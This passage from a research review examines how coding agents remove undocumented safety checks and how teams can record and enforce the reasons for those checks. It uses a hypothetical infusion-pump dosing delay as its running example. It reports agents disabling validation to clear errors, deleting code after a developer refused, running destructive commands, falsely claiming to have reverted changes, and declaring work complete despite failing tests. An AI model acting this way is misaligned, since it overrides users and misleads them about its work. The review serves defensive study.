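These figures cover only weaknesses that a pull request adds, because Sakib and colleagues discarded every deleted line before the analysis. An agent could have removed a permission check in each of the 4,022 pull requests without changing the result. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a study of nearly 30,000 agent pull requests, also checks only added lines for security smells.

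Comparing code before and after a change can detect some removals. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) made this comparison for "silent" agent pull requests, those that attracted no discussion, and found that 93% to 100% of them, depending on the agent, left the number of vulnerabilities unchanged. This is reassuring about common weaknesses, but a pull request that fixes one vulnerability and adds another also leaves the total unchanged, and a scanner would miss a missing delay between doses because it has no pattern for it.

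*SWE-chat* (2026), which records real sessions between developers and agents, looks more alarming. Commits that agents wrote almost entirely introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of commits that people wrote alone. The two findings can both be true, because vulnerabilities can be several times more common in agents' commits and still appear in only a small share of them. Rabbi and colleagues found that even pull requests intended to improve security sometimes add weaknesses, including injection flaws, which let an attacker slip commands into a program's input.

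Sakib and colleagues also found 74 genuine passwords or keys in the pull requests. People rather than agents had added 67.6% of them. Reviewers and automated tools raised no warning about 60 of the 74. A plain-text password is easy to recognize as dangerous, so reviewers who miss one will probably also miss the deletion of a delay whose purpose they don't know.

### What users report to bug trackers

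In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) studied complaints about harm during ordinary use, excluding deliberate attacks. They collected 16,586 GitHub issues, which are public reports filed by users, from the repositories of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and three people read the candidates and confirmed 547 safety failures.

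Al Hasan drafted a set of categories from 185 research papers and 118 of the issues, then trained two other people to apply them. On two test sets of 30 and 39 issues, their labels agreed almost perfectly with Al Hasan's. The three then labelled the remaining issues and settled disagreements by discussion. The final scheme has 33 types of failure, and an issue can be labelled with several of them.

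Of the 547 failures, 326 (60%) were rated high or critical. High means severe damage that would take a lot of work to repair, and critical means immediate and irreversible harm. The most common type was violating a constraint or instruction, which appeared in 40.4% of the failures. Destructive operations, such as deleting files without permission, appeared in 24.5%, and getting around access controls in 18.3%.

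The category behind the 40.4% covers limits that the user had stated explicitly, so the figure does not measure forgotten reasons. In one case, a user told Claude Code to add new code without modifying any that existed. It changed a configuration file anyway, the system failed to start, and the agent then wrongly reported that it had undone the change. By contrast, an agent that deletes the 240-second refusal may not break any instruction it has received.

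Two other reports, both on Claude Code's public tracker, describe agents disabling protective code. In issue 5854, the agent had to fix type errors, which occur when code supplies one kind of value where another is expected, such as text for a number. It commented out the validation code, so it no longer ran, and left notes to finish the job later. Al Hasan and Biswas rated this medium severity and elsewhere in the paper describe the disabled code as security logic.

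Nothing suggests that the agent misunderstood what the validation was for. According to the report, it later admitted to "taking shortcuts", but this is weak evidence of the cause because a model may agree with a user who accuses it. The edit is still a clear example of an agent removing a protection because that was the easiest way to make an error disappear.

In issue 7525, a developer was building a filter that used a list of offensive words to stop people from registering with offensive names. The agent treated the list as offensive content and proposed a change. The developer chose "No", but the agent deleted the code anyway. A comment explaining the list might have corrected the misreading, but it would not necessarily have stopped an agent that ignored a direct refusal.

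Issue 9551 describes a near miss in which written context made things worse. An agent relied on a CLAUDE.md file that was eight days out of date, wrongly concluded that a website's login system was broken, and proposed deleting the working code and rebuilding the system. Ghimire and Damian found that few statements about file locations go stale, but this case shows that even one outdated statement could do a lot of damage if an agent acts on it without checking the code.

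### Why the reports give no failure rate

Nobody knows how many agent sessions produced the 547 failures. If they came from a hundred thousand sessions, the risk to a typical user would be a thousand times higher than if they came from a hundred million. Bug fixing and setup account for over 65% of the failures, but those may be the tasks people most often give agents.

Al Hasan and Biswas accept that their data cannot show which tasks are riskiest, but they still conclude that the risk of catastrophic failure rises with an agent's autonomy. Their data cannot establish this because it includes failures but no successes. The conclusion is plausible, though, since an agent without write access to a database can't delete it.

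People are also more likely to file a report when they are angry or have lost a lot of work. In the title of issue 5854, a user complains that Claude seems trained to "always prefer the easy way out at any cost". Such a user may describe the event accurately, but the many users whose sessions were uneventful do not file reports. The 60% severity figure therefore covers only reported failures and probably overstates how serious a typical failure is. Many of the cases also involve Claude Code, and Al Hasan and Biswas attribute this to its popularity and busy issue tracker.

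The same selection hides the losses that matter most here, because a user has to notice a failure and connect it to the agent before reporting it. If an agent deleted the dosing delay, the hospital might not notice for months, and its investigators would have little reason to post their findings on a coding tool's bug tracker.

### Company accounts and the Linux kernel

A company's own analysis of an incident, called a postmortem, could fill this gap because its engineers can ask one another what they knew. No company or AI laboratory seems to have published one in which an agent deleted a protection because nobody had recorded why it was there.

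The closest case is from June 2026. According to Unblocked's *The Snowflake Copilot Autofix Incident*, a refactor in a public code library from the data company Snowflake removed input sanitization, which makes untrusted text harmless before a program uses it. Unblocked says nobody remembered why that code was there. An AI reviewer and a human reviewer both approved the change, and five days later an AI security agent from the company Wiz exploited the gap. Unblocked blames missing context, not too much automation.

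Unblocked sells software that supplies context to AI tools, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation. Its account of what Snowflake's engineers remembered also comes from outside Snowflake. Because Unblocked blames the AI for approving the deletion, the case is better evidence about automated review than about agents' edits. Sanitization is a familiar protection, so a reviewer with only general knowledge could have questioned its removal.

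A smaller but better-documented case comes from the Linux kernel. *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025) describes a patch that a language model wrote entirely, including its explanation. Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, reviewed and tested the patch and submitted it under his own name. The patch also removed the `__read_mostly` marker, which identifies data that rarely changes so that the kernel can store it for faster access.

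The maintainer who accepted the patch, posting as nevets (2025) in *ReviewGPT*, admitted that he had missed the removal. He had assumed that Levin wrote the code and that Levin would not have "lightly removed" the marker without mentioning it. On reflection, he thought the removal was probably harmless, because speed did not matter much there, but belonged in a separate patch.

The marker affects speed, not safety, but a safety check could be deleted unnoticed in the same way. Reviewers save time by trusting that a colleague who deletes something has thought about it. That trust is misplaced if a model made the deletion and the colleague did not notice it either.

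The same patch also removed a comment correctly. The old code set a table's size to 128, with a comment that the size must be a power of two. The new code specifies the exponent, 7, and the program calculates the size from it. Any exponent gives a power of two, so the comment is no longer needed.

Kernel developers then debated whether contributors should disclose their use of AI. In Corbet (2025), *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development*, David Hildenbrand worries that contributors who cannot explain their own patches will pass his questions to the tool that wrote them. Al Viro wants every patch, whatever its origin, to have a person behind it who can answer questions about it. That person would help preserve the reasons for new code, though not necessarily the reasons for the code it replaces.

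Other widely reported incidents are less relevant to this subject. Fortune (2026) describes how an AI agent erased the live database of a website run by the developer Alexey Grigorev. A setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. Grigorev wrote that letting the agent handle the changes from start to finish had removed safety checks that should have prevented the deletion. He had given up those checks himself, and no one had forgotten what they were for.

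A separate Fortune (2026) article relays a Financial Times report that an internal Amazon document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributes the incident's wide impact to its own systems, which let a user error spread further than it should have.

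Amazon also disputed a report that its AI coding tools had caused outages in its cloud business. GeekWire reports that the company acknowledged one limited disruption in December 2025 and attributed it to a user's error in setting access controls.

### How the records compare with the experiments

In the experiments, an agent's mistakes seemed to depend heavily on what it was asked to do, and the pull requests fit this pattern. Agents made breaking changes more than twice as often when refactoring as when fixing bugs. People made them slightly less often when refactoring, so the agents' higher rate doesn't seem to come from refactoring being riskier for everyone.

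In issue 5854, the agent cleared an error by removing the validation code that triggered it. Agents in Wynter's experiment did much the same when they deleted a validator to satisfy a rule about imports. Al Hasan and Biswas call this evasive repair, and found it in only 13 of the 547 failures. It may be rare, or users may be missing it because it makes the visible error go away.

Both kinds of evidence also show agents breaking written rules. The 40.4% in the incident study is a share of failures, while the 34% in SWE-Gate is a share of successful bug fixes, so neither can be used to confirm the other.

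In the experiments, agents also added unnecessary precautions and kept code they should have deleted. These habits rarely appear in the incident reports, but they could still be very common. A redundant check annoys a reviewer, but few people would report it as a safety failure.

The incident reports show that agents can also cause harm by running commands, a danger that most editing experiments cannot detect. An agent can delete the database directly without changing any safety check in the code. In the dosing service, an agent investigating a fault might send a test command to a real pump from its own terminal, where the 240-second refusal does not apply.

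Real sessions are easier to use than benchmarks for studying whether agents ask before removing something puzzling, because benchmarks often have nobody to answer. *SWE-chat* found that agents such as Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only 3% of turns. Most turns probably need no question, so the figure does not show that agents ask too rarely. But agents in these sessions also seldom signaled uncertainty, and people usually caught errors only when they inspected the work themselves. A user who asks for simpler retry code therefore shouldn't count on the agent to ask what the delay is for.

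## Trials of giving agents the reasons in writing

Agents seldom ask why a puzzling line exists, so a team that wants them to know the reason has to write it where they will read it anyway. In trials, context files have had little effect on whether agents' code works, while architecture documents and recorded decisions have had large effects on whether the code follows the team's design. Hardly any trials separate the effect of stating a rule from the effect of giving the reason for it.

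### Five places to put a reason

| Place | When the agent reads it | How it goes stale | What it costs in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment beside the check | When it opens that part of the file | Someone changes the code or the pump but not the comment | A few lines, only when the file is open |
| Context file | At the start of every session | Someone changes the code or the pump but not the file | The whole file, in every session |
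| Decision record | When a search or a link leads to it | A later decision replaces it and nobody marks it as superseded | About a page, when opened |
| Commit message | When it looks through the history | Circumstances change, and only a later commit can correct it | One message, plus whatever else the search returns |
| Retrieved memory | When a search tool matches it to the task | Circumstances change but the entry stays in the store | The entries retrieved |

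A context file is the surest way to put text in front of an agent, but it also adds the most reading, because every agent receives it whatever the task. If a hospital explained its pump there, even an agent changing the colour of a button would have to read the explanation. The median set of instructions in Zarzycki's census had 818 words, and a tenth of the sets had more than 3,000.

An agent that reads a rule at the start of a session may not follow it. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that configuration files have no built-in way to confirm that an agent followed them. Ghimire and Damian cite it as finding that agents follow instructions less well as a session goes on.

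Where the text appears also affects how much authority it has. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* explains that an agent's software presents the context file to the model as instructions, but presents code, including comments, as the output of a file-reading tool. AI companies train models to rank instructions above tool output so that malicious text hidden in a file cannot take control of an agent.

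When the file and the code disagreed about a convention, agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still usually followed the file. One sentence in the user's own instruction file, telling agents to follow the code when it disagrees with the documentation, raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

That sentence would protect the 240-second refusal from an outdated instruction to resend after ten seconds. But if the hospital bought a pump that takes 300 seconds to respond, and an engineer corrected the context file before anyone corrected the code, an agent following the same sentence would keep the delay that is too short. The agent would probably mention that the file and the code differ, since the sentence also includes that instruction and both agents did so in all 160 runs. For a safety limit,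 it would be better for the agent to stop and ask which number is right.

Agents may also give a comment less weight than the user's request, because only the request is an instruction. The ParanoiaEval results support this, though they have other possible explanations. An agent asked to simplify the code could therefore remove a check despite a comment asking agents to keep it.

### The dosing reason in three forms

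A useful note about the 240-second refusal needs to name the hazard, the assumption behind the number and the condition under which someone may remove the check. As a comment, it could look like this:

```
# SAFETY: prevents a double dose.
# If the pump is silent, it may already have given the dose.
# Assumes a pump that gave a dose reports it within 180 s
# (slowest reply on a busy ward network), plus a 60 s margin.
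# Applies to every dose command, whatever code sends it.
# Remove only when every pump in use discards duplicates.
# Details: docs/decisions/0007-delay-between-doses.md
if seconds_since_last_command < 240:
    refuse()
```

An agent asked to simplify the retry code could hardly miss this. An agent adding an urgent-dose button in another file might never open it. The decision record has room for the rejected alternative and for the people who buy pumps:

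```
7. Refuse a second dose command for 240 seconds

STATUS
Accepted.

The hazard is that the patient receives one prescribed dose twice. When an acknowledgement is late, the service cannot determine whether the pump gave the dose. The slowest acknowledgement we measured on a busy ward network took 180 seconds.

CONSIDERED OPTIONS
* Number the commands so the pump can discard duplicates
    Rejected, because this pump model ignores the numbers
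* Refuse any second command within 240 seconds
    Good, because it allows 60 seconds beyond the slowest reply
    Bad, because a nurse must wait to give a legitimate second dose

DECISION
We will refuse every dose command, from any part of the software,
within 240 seconds of the last command to the same pump.

CONSEQUENCES
We assume that a pump which gave a dose reports it within 180 seconds.
Review this record before buying a pump or changing the network.
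If a pump can take longer to report, lengthen the delay.
Remove the delay only when every pump in use discards duplicates.
```

The third form follows *Lore*, the March 2026 proposal for commit messages that agents can search. A Lore message begins with why the author made the change and ends with trailers, which are labelled lines that Git can pick out automatically. Lore's own labels include Constraint, Rejected, Directive, Tested and Not-tested. It has none for a hazard or an assumption, but it lets teams add their own, as this example does:

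```
Prevent a double dose when the pump acknowledges late

The retry code resends a command after ten seconds without a response, but the pump may already have given the dose. Any second command within 240 seconds of the last one should therefore be refused.

Hazard: One prescribed dose reaches the patient twice
Assumption: A pump that gave a dose reports it within 180 seconds
Constraint: Every dose command must respect the delay
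Rejected: Number the commands | this pump model ignores the numbers
Confidence: medium
Directive: Remove only when every pump in use discards duplicates
Tested: A lost command, sent again, gives one dose (simulator)
Not-tested: Late acknowledgement; the simulator cannot delay a reply
```

The last line may be the most valuable because neither of the other forms includes it. If an agent deleted the refusal and every test still passed, it would learn from this line that the tests never covered the danger.

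*Lore* argues that a commit message cannot get out of sync with the code because Git stores both together permanently. That is true of the change the message describes, but the assumption about the pump can still become false, and because the message is permanent, nobody can correct it. *Lore* proposes a command for finding constraints that may be outdated. It also concedes that decision records suit decisions that affect many parts of a system, and a limit on every dose command is one of these.

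Lore has not been tested. Its paper proposes a six-month trial in which two teams work on the same project and only one uses the format. The trial would measure outcomes such as how often agents propose an approach the team has already rejected. With only two teams, the effect of the format would be hard to separate from ordinary differences between the teams.

### Context files and working code

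In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether context files help agents complete programming tasks. They took 300 tasks from popular Python projects that had no context files, and built 138 more from 12 lesser-known projects that did. Four combinations of agent and model attempted the tasks without a context file and with one generated by a model. For the lesser-known projects, they also attempted the tasks with the context file the developers had written.

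Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set of tasks and 2% on the second, and the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant. Generated files increased the cost of a task by 20% and 23% on the two sets, and the developers' files increased it by about 19%.

The agents did follow the instructions. When the file mentioned a package manager called uv, they used it 1.6 times per task, and they almost never used it otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which accounts for much of the extra cost. Overviews of the project's layout did not help them find the right files sooner.

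Following instructions did not improve the success rate, perhaps because of how the study measured success. Gloaguen and colleagues designed the tests for their new tasks to accept any code that met the task description, so an agent got no credit for obeying a project rule that the description left out. If a context file had led an agent to keep the 240-second refusal, the results would have shown only the file's extra cost. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend context files for requirements that an agent cannot find elsewhere.

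Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found that agents worked faster with a context file. They had Codex recreate 124 small pull requests from ten projects, once with the project's AGENTS.md and once without. With the file, the median time per task fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds (28.6%), and the median amount of text the model wrote fell by 16.6%. The researchers inspected 50 results to check that the agent had made a serious attempt, but did not measure whether the code was correct.

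The two studies can both be right, because a faster run doesn't always cost less. In Lulla and colleagues' trial, the median total amount of text the agent read and wrote was about 1% higher with the file. The trial was also limited to changes of at most 100 lines, in projects whose files covered conventions, architecture and the purpose of the project. An agent making a small change may benefit more from being told where things are, since searching would otherwise take up a larger share of its time.

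*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* proposes a different explanation, that each study happened to use tasks of the right difficulty for different agents. It says Gloaguen and colleagues tested agents from the Claude family, but they also tested Codex, and its costs rose too. The choice of agent therefore cannot explain the whole disagreement.

That paper's trial compared no context, a full context file and a set of pages the agent could open on demand. Across 288 runs, Claude Code's success rate stayed between 53% and 56%, and Codex's between 53% and 59%. With only 17 tasks, the trial would have missed even a 30-point improvement more than 40% of the time. The runs that narrowly failed were more informative, showing that the agents had made programming mistakes, such as introducing a bug into an otherwise complete optimisation, that no fact about the project would have prevented.

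### A rule that one agent read too strictly

A written rule can also make an agent's work worse. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four agents a 278-word file of rules for software that handles money and health records. The agents worked on small projects in payments, insurance claims, scheduling and access control, and hidden tests checked their work. Claude Code worked on 20 projects and the others on about 12 each. In other runs, the agents had either no file or a file of similar length with no checkable rules.

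The agents passed 98.2% of the hidden tests without a file, 97.0% with the neutral file and 90.9% with the rules. Nearly all of the drop came from Codex CLI, which fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents each changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

The trouble came from a rule about requests that might be sent twice. Any code answering such a request had to require a unique key from the sender so that it could recognise a repeat. The rule's example was payments. The dosing designers had considered the same protection, in the form of numbered commands. Other lines required the agents to do exactly what each task asked and to choose the strictest reading when in doubt.

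Codex CLI wrote code that required a key even for requests where the task had not mentioned one, including in scheduling and access-control projects. The hidden tests sent no key, so the code rejected their requests. In 11 of its 36 steps, Codex CLI reported that the task was complete when the code passed the agent's own tests but fewer than half of the hidden ones. The 11 steps came from only four projects, because each later step built on the first mistake.

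Dhuri wrote both the rules and the tests, and accepts that Codex CLI's reading of the rule was defensible. The trial also had little chance of showing a benefit, because the agents made none of the mistakes it was designed to detect, with or without the rules. The result is good evidence that an ambiguous rule can cause problems, but not that rules files do more harm than good.

The file gave no reason for requiring the key. If it had included a note that a repeated payment request could charge a customer twice, Codex CLI might have considered whether repeating a scheduling request would do any harm. Or it might still have required the key everywhere. Dhuri did not test a version of the file with reasons.

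### Architecture documents and recorded decisions

Written guidance has looked much more useful in trials that measured whether code followed a design. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 built the same system three times with a prose description of its intended architecture and three times without. The description raised the overall quality score from 5.08 to 8.42, compliance with the design's constraints by 5 points, and adherence to the architecture by 4.67. Without it, the agent still built every feature, but put the data in one shared store instead of keeping the services separate.

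Part of this gain comes from how it was measured, because an agent can hardly follow a design it hasn't been given. The result does show that the agent could apply the description. Ghimire and Damian cite another study, by Cervantes, Kazman and Cai, in which an architecture document also made a model's code conform better to the intended design.

Dillon and Varanasi (2026), in *Context-Augmented Code Generation*, tested whether a coding agent would follow decisions that the code revealed only partly or not at all. Claude Code attempted eight tasks on an invented analytics product, either with the code alone or with Brief, a commercial system that retrieves a team's recorded decisions. In one task, it had to add a data export button. A compliance rule required the export to use an audit-logging function that was already in the code, but nothing in the code showed that using it was compulsory.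 Across all eight tasks, the agent followed 46% of the decisions without Brief and 95% with it, weighted by importance.

Dillon and Varanasi say that the agent without Brief followed every decision visible in the code, but in their breakdown the agent missed three of these decisions at least once. It passed 8 of 11 checks on visible decisions and 2 of 8 on decisions that were hidden or only partly visible. The agent still did clearly better on visible decisions, which suggests that a team should first write down whatever an agent cannot work out from the code.

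It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the recorded decisions. Brief also wrote a detailed specification before the coding began and answered the agent's questions during the work, and the agent had 30 minutes per task instead of five. Dillon and Varanasi, who work for the company that makes Brief, acknowledge that they cannot separate these effects.

The extra planning may well explain why the gain was much larger than in SWE-Shield, where supplying constraints reduced violations by at most about six points. Brief picked out the decisions that applied to each task and turned them into requirements before the agent wrote any code, whereas the SWE-Shield agents received their constraints when they already had a patch to revise. If this explanation is right, the hospital should give an agent the dosing record while it is still planning the urgent-dose button.

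### The rule and the reason for it

In all of these trials, the written guidance given to agents contained either rules alone or rules mixed with explanations. Brief, for example, retrieved the audit-logging rule with its rationale. The trials therefore cannot show whether agents would have done as well with the rules alone.

The hospital could write a rule, "Never send two dose commands within 240 seconds", or a reason, "A pump that has given a dose may take 180 seconds to report it, and a second command would then cause an overdose." An agent simplifying the retry code would probably keep the delay after reading either. The rule may even be better for the urgent-dose button, because it plainly covers every command. But an agent given only the rule can't tell when a new pump makes the delay too short or unnecessary.

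A reason should help most in situations that nobody foresaw when writing the rule. The trials mainly tested whether agents followed guidance in situations it was meant to cover, where a rule without a reason may work just as well, so they could easily have missed the main benefit of giving reasons.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) recommends stating the rationale with every rule for an AI agent, on the grounds that people follow rules more consistently when they understand them. It is reasonable to guess that the same holds for language models, since they learn from human writing, but research on people is only indirect evidence.

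In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, one project's context file warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. As the paper quotes it, the warning states this fact without telling the agent what to do about it. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without any context, 2.44 times with the file and 1.67 times when it could look up the same information. However, the researcher noticed this pattern only afterwards, in a handful of tasks, and Codex worked no faster with the warning.

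Reasons also helped Chakrabarti's AI maintainers discard unnecessary writing instructions. But an agent that knows the reason for a safety check might use it to justify bypassing the check, for instance by assuming that the hospital's network must be faster by now. A stated condition for removal makes this harder, because the agent would need evidence about the pumps, not just a plausible argument.

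### Systems for collecting the reasons

None of this helps unless someone writes the reasons down, and several groups have built tools to make that easier. Krijgsman and colleagues designed a tool that questions engineers before they write any code and turns their answers into decision records. The researchers evaluated the records, partly by having a language model compare them with reference answers, but did not test whether agents respect the constraints after reading the records.

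*Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a prototype for people who need to understand a system. Users link goals, decisions, code and tests on a map, then write guided routes through them. AI helpers compare the map with recent changes and suggest what to update. But by default people write the explanations, because Storey believes the effort of writing builds understanding.

In one evening of AI-assisted work, Storey made more than 20 commits without recording any of the decisions. The next day, a helper tool that Storey invented found that one of the commits contradicted a decision record still marked as accepted. A new colleague who trusted the record would have believed the opposite of what the code did. The tool is a promising way to catch outdated records, but this is one episode in Storey's own project. Storey calls the tool a proposition and has not yet shown that it reduces cognitive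 or intent debt.

*Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes one such system at Yahoo, which packaged its procedures and policies into 87 skills that agents can load when they need them. In an anonymous survey, 67 engineers estimated that the skills saved them an average of 2.6 hours a week. The report comes from a Yahoo employee, and the time savings don't show that agents preserved any particular safeguard.

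*Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (Dhanyamraju and Raghav, 2026) describes a shared memory that selected teams at the software company SAP use to collect lessons from agents' work. When an agent changes its local notes, a script prompts the user for permission to share the change. Other programs then rewrite the note as a question and answer, check it for secrets and unsafe code, and compare it with existing entries. Agents on other projects can search the results. By 22 July 2026, the system had turned 900 contributions into 1,144 memories, but its effect on coding tasks was still under evaluation.

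Dhanyamraju and Raghav warn that the system can give agents a wrong memory until enough readers report the mistake. The system might also rank a correct memory about a rare hazard too low, because its trust ranking depends partly on how recent an entry is and on readers' votes. A note about the pump's 180-second delay might fall in the ranking as it ages, even though it is still true, and it would attract few votes because agents seldom work on that code.

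## Turning constraints into checks that run

A note in a comment, a decision record or a shared memory protects the patient only if an agent reads it and sees that it applies. An executable constraint is a test, static rule or runtime check that fails when code violates the constraint. It works even if the agent has never opened the decision record, and its failure message can include the reason, so the agent sees it just after breaking the constraint. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, agents repaired far more violations when a checker pointed them out.

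### From a sentence to a check

A programmer or an agent can turn parts of the hospital's decision record into code in several ways:

| Form | How it works | Example for the dosing service |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Runs the program on prepared inputs | A pump that acknowledges late gives only one dose |
| Static rule | Looks for a pattern in the code without running it | The number in the refusal is at least 240 |
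| Architecture-conformance rule | Compares the dependencies between parts of the program with the permitted ones | Only the dosing module uses the pump's driver |
| Runtime assertion | Checks a condition while the real system runs | Every pump that gives a dose reports it within 180 seconds |

Architecture rules that run as checks are older than coding agents. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) names ArchUnit and jQAssistant as tools that run such rules automatically on every proposed change. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes an OpenAI team that relied on these rules to build a product of about a million lines with no handwritten code. When written guidance fell short, the team turned it into code. The team also wrote the error messages as repair instructions, because an agent reads them when a check fails. This is a company's account of its own agent,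 and it includes no comparison with a team that worked without the rules.

Some constraints are hard to turn into code. "Keep the retry code simple" is too vague for a program to check. "Review this record before buying a pump" concerns a purchase, which no program in the repository can observe. Other constraints depend on what code is for. In the editor Visual Studio Code, for example, components must not use one another's storage keys, but a program cannot easily work out which component a key belongs to.

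A team can sometimes check a consequence of the constraint instead. The dosing service can't detect that someone has bought a new pump, but it can raise an alarm when a real acknowledgement takes longer than 180 seconds. Because of the 60-second margin, an acknowledgement that took 200 seconds would reveal the false assumption before any patient received a second dose.

### A test with a late acknowledgement

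The original tests missed the danger because the simulated pump acknowledged every command at once or ignored it completely. This test adds a late reply:

```
# OWNER: pump safety team
# ASSUMES: a pump that gave a dose reports it within 180 s
# REMOVE WHEN: every pump in use discards duplicates
def test_late_acknowledgement_gives_one_dose():
    clock = SimulatedClock()
    pump = SimulatedPump(clock, acknowledges_after=180)
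    service = DosingService(pump, clock)

    service.give_dose()
    clock.advance(seconds=600)

    assert pump.doses_given == 1, (
        "HAZARD: the patient received one prescribed dose more than once. "
        "A pump can take 180 s to report a dose, so the service must "
        "refuse any second command for 240 s. Before changing the code "
        "or this test, read docs/decisions/0007-delay-between-doses.md"
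    )
```

The simulated clock jumps ahead, so the test takes almost no real time. If an agent deletes the refusal, the service resends the command after ten seconds, the simulated pump gives another dose, and the test fails. The test also fails if the agent shortens the delay to a minute. If the agent replaces the delay with numbered commands, the test still fails, as long as the simulated pump ignores the numbers like the real one does.

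The test misses other mistakes. If an agent shortens the delay to 190 seconds, the acknowledgement still arrives first and the test passes, but most of the safety margin is gone. The static rule would catch that change. The test also passes if the hospital runs two copies of the service, or if an urgent-dose button sends commands straight to the pump.

The team could write another test that presses the button 20 seconds after a routine dose, but somebody would have to think of every new route to test. The architecture rule covers routes nobody has thought of, as long as they use the driver. Moving the refusal into the driver, where it would check every command, may be safer still, but two copies of the service would then need a shared record of the last command.

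If the hospital buys a pump that takes 300 seconds to report a dose, the test still passes, because the simulated pump takes 180. Of the four checks, only the runtime assertion examines the real pump.

### ContextCov

Writing checks by hand is more work for people who already neglect to write down their reasons. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a system that generates checks from the context files developers already have. It works in four steps:

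1. ContextCov splits the file into separate instructions and keeps the headings above each one. "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" should apply only to backend tests.
2. A language model uses the headings to rewrite each instruction as a rule that makes sense by itself.
3. The model sorts the rules. Process rules govern commands, such as which package manager to run. Source rules govern patterns in the code. Architectural rules govern how the parts fit together, and the model separates those that an ordinary program can check from those that need judgement.
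4. For every rule that an ordinary program can check, the model writes a short piece of Python. ContextCov stores it with the original instruction so that developers can inspect, edit or disable it.

To enforce a process rule, ContextCov places a small program with the same name as the real command where the computer will find it first. When an agent types `npm run compile`, this substitute runs instead and either passes the command on or blocks it and displays the reason. ContextCov checks source rules by parsing the code and searching for forbidden patterns, and architectural rules by mapping which files import which. Rules that need judgement go to a language model, which can only warn.

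ContextCov interprets ambiguous instructions strictly. Given the instruction "Use pnpm", it blocks three other package managers everywhere in the project. Sharma argues that developers can correct a false alarm but may never notice a missed violation. Strictness is sensible for safety constraints, although a team that gets many false alarms may start to disable the checks.

Sharma first ran ContextCov on 723 popular repositories, where it produced 46,316 checks. About a quarter needed a model's judgement. Of the 34,374 that were ordinary programs, all but one had valid syntax, though a valid program can still test the wrong thing. Of all the checks, 24% found at least one violation in the existing code. Strict interpretation probably inflates that figure, though Ghimire and Damian also found that projects often break their own rules from the day they write them.

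In a later version of the study, agents attempted 300 bug-fixing tasks. With ContextCov, their changes followed the rules in 88.3% of tasks. Sharma compared this with giving agents only the instructions and asking a model to reflect on whether the work complied. The better alternative reached 67.0% and the other 50.3%. Agents using ContextCov solved 57.3% of the tasks, so in at least 31% they followed the rules without fixing the bug.

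The comparison is biased towards ContextCov because its checks scored all three groups, but only one group had received feedback from those checks while working. About one in six of the violations it reported was a false alarm, so some of the improvement may come from agents obeying rules that nobody intended. A model had also written the instruction files for projects that lacked them. The result is good evidence that agents respond to a check that blocks them, but weaker evidence that ContextCov enforces what maintainers want.

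For the dosing service, ContextCov could turn "Only the dosing module may use the pump's driver" into an import check that catches the urgent-dose button. "Never send two dose commands within 240 seconds" is harder because ContextCov's checks do not observe the program as it runs. ContextCov would probably leave this rule to the judging model, or check only that the number 240 is still in the code, so the hospital would still need the test.

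### Looking for violations of decision records

A language model could also compare a decision record with the code, without anyone writing a check. Su and colleagues tried this in a February 2026 study of 980 records from 109 repositories. Their software extracted 1,471 decisions and kept the 1,317 that had not been rejected, replaced or left in draft. For each one, it retrieved the five pieces of source code that seemed closest in meaning.

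Marco-o1, a small reasoning model, then judged whether the code followed the decision, broke it, or was not enough to tell. Three other small models received the same material and Marco-o1's answer, then gave their own.

The models' answers matched 83.3% of the time, but they would have matched 39.7% of the time by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

```
         observed agreement − chance agreement     0.833 − 0.397
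kappa =  -------------------------------------  =  -------------  ≈  0.72
                 1 − chance agreement                1 − 0.397
```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.72 is fairly high. But the other three models had seen Marco-o1's answer and may have followed it, so their agreement is weak evidence that the answer was right.

The human check is more informative. Three researchers judged a sample of 305 decisions and found that the models' accuracy ranged from 83% (Llama 3.1) to 91% (Marco-o1). The table shows how often each model recognised each kind of case.

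| Correct answer | Marco-o1 | Mistral-Nemo | Qwen3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code follows the decision | 100% | 96% | 98% | 79% |
| The code breaks the decision | 88% | 77% | 92% | 85% |
| The code is insufficient to answer | 69% | 64% | 67% | 92% |

Three of the models did worst when the code could not settle the question. To get these cases right, a model has to say that the evidence is missing instead of drawing a conclusion from the code it has. Llama 3.1 did better only because it overused that answer, which was wrong 42% of the times it gave it. For a safety constraint, the most dangerous mistake is to report compliance that the code cannot show. About a tenth of Marco-o1's reports of compliance were wrong.

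At least one model misjudged 92 of the 305 decisions. Of these 92, 42% concerned infrastructure and deployment, and 26% concerned broad principles or intentions. Su and colleagues do not report how common each type was in the whole sample, so these percentages are not error rates. Deployment decisions were probably harder to judge because the models received only source code, and deployment settings are often in other kinds of file. The instructions also told the models to treat a decision as broken if the five pieces of code showed no trace of it, even though the relevant code could have been elsewhere.

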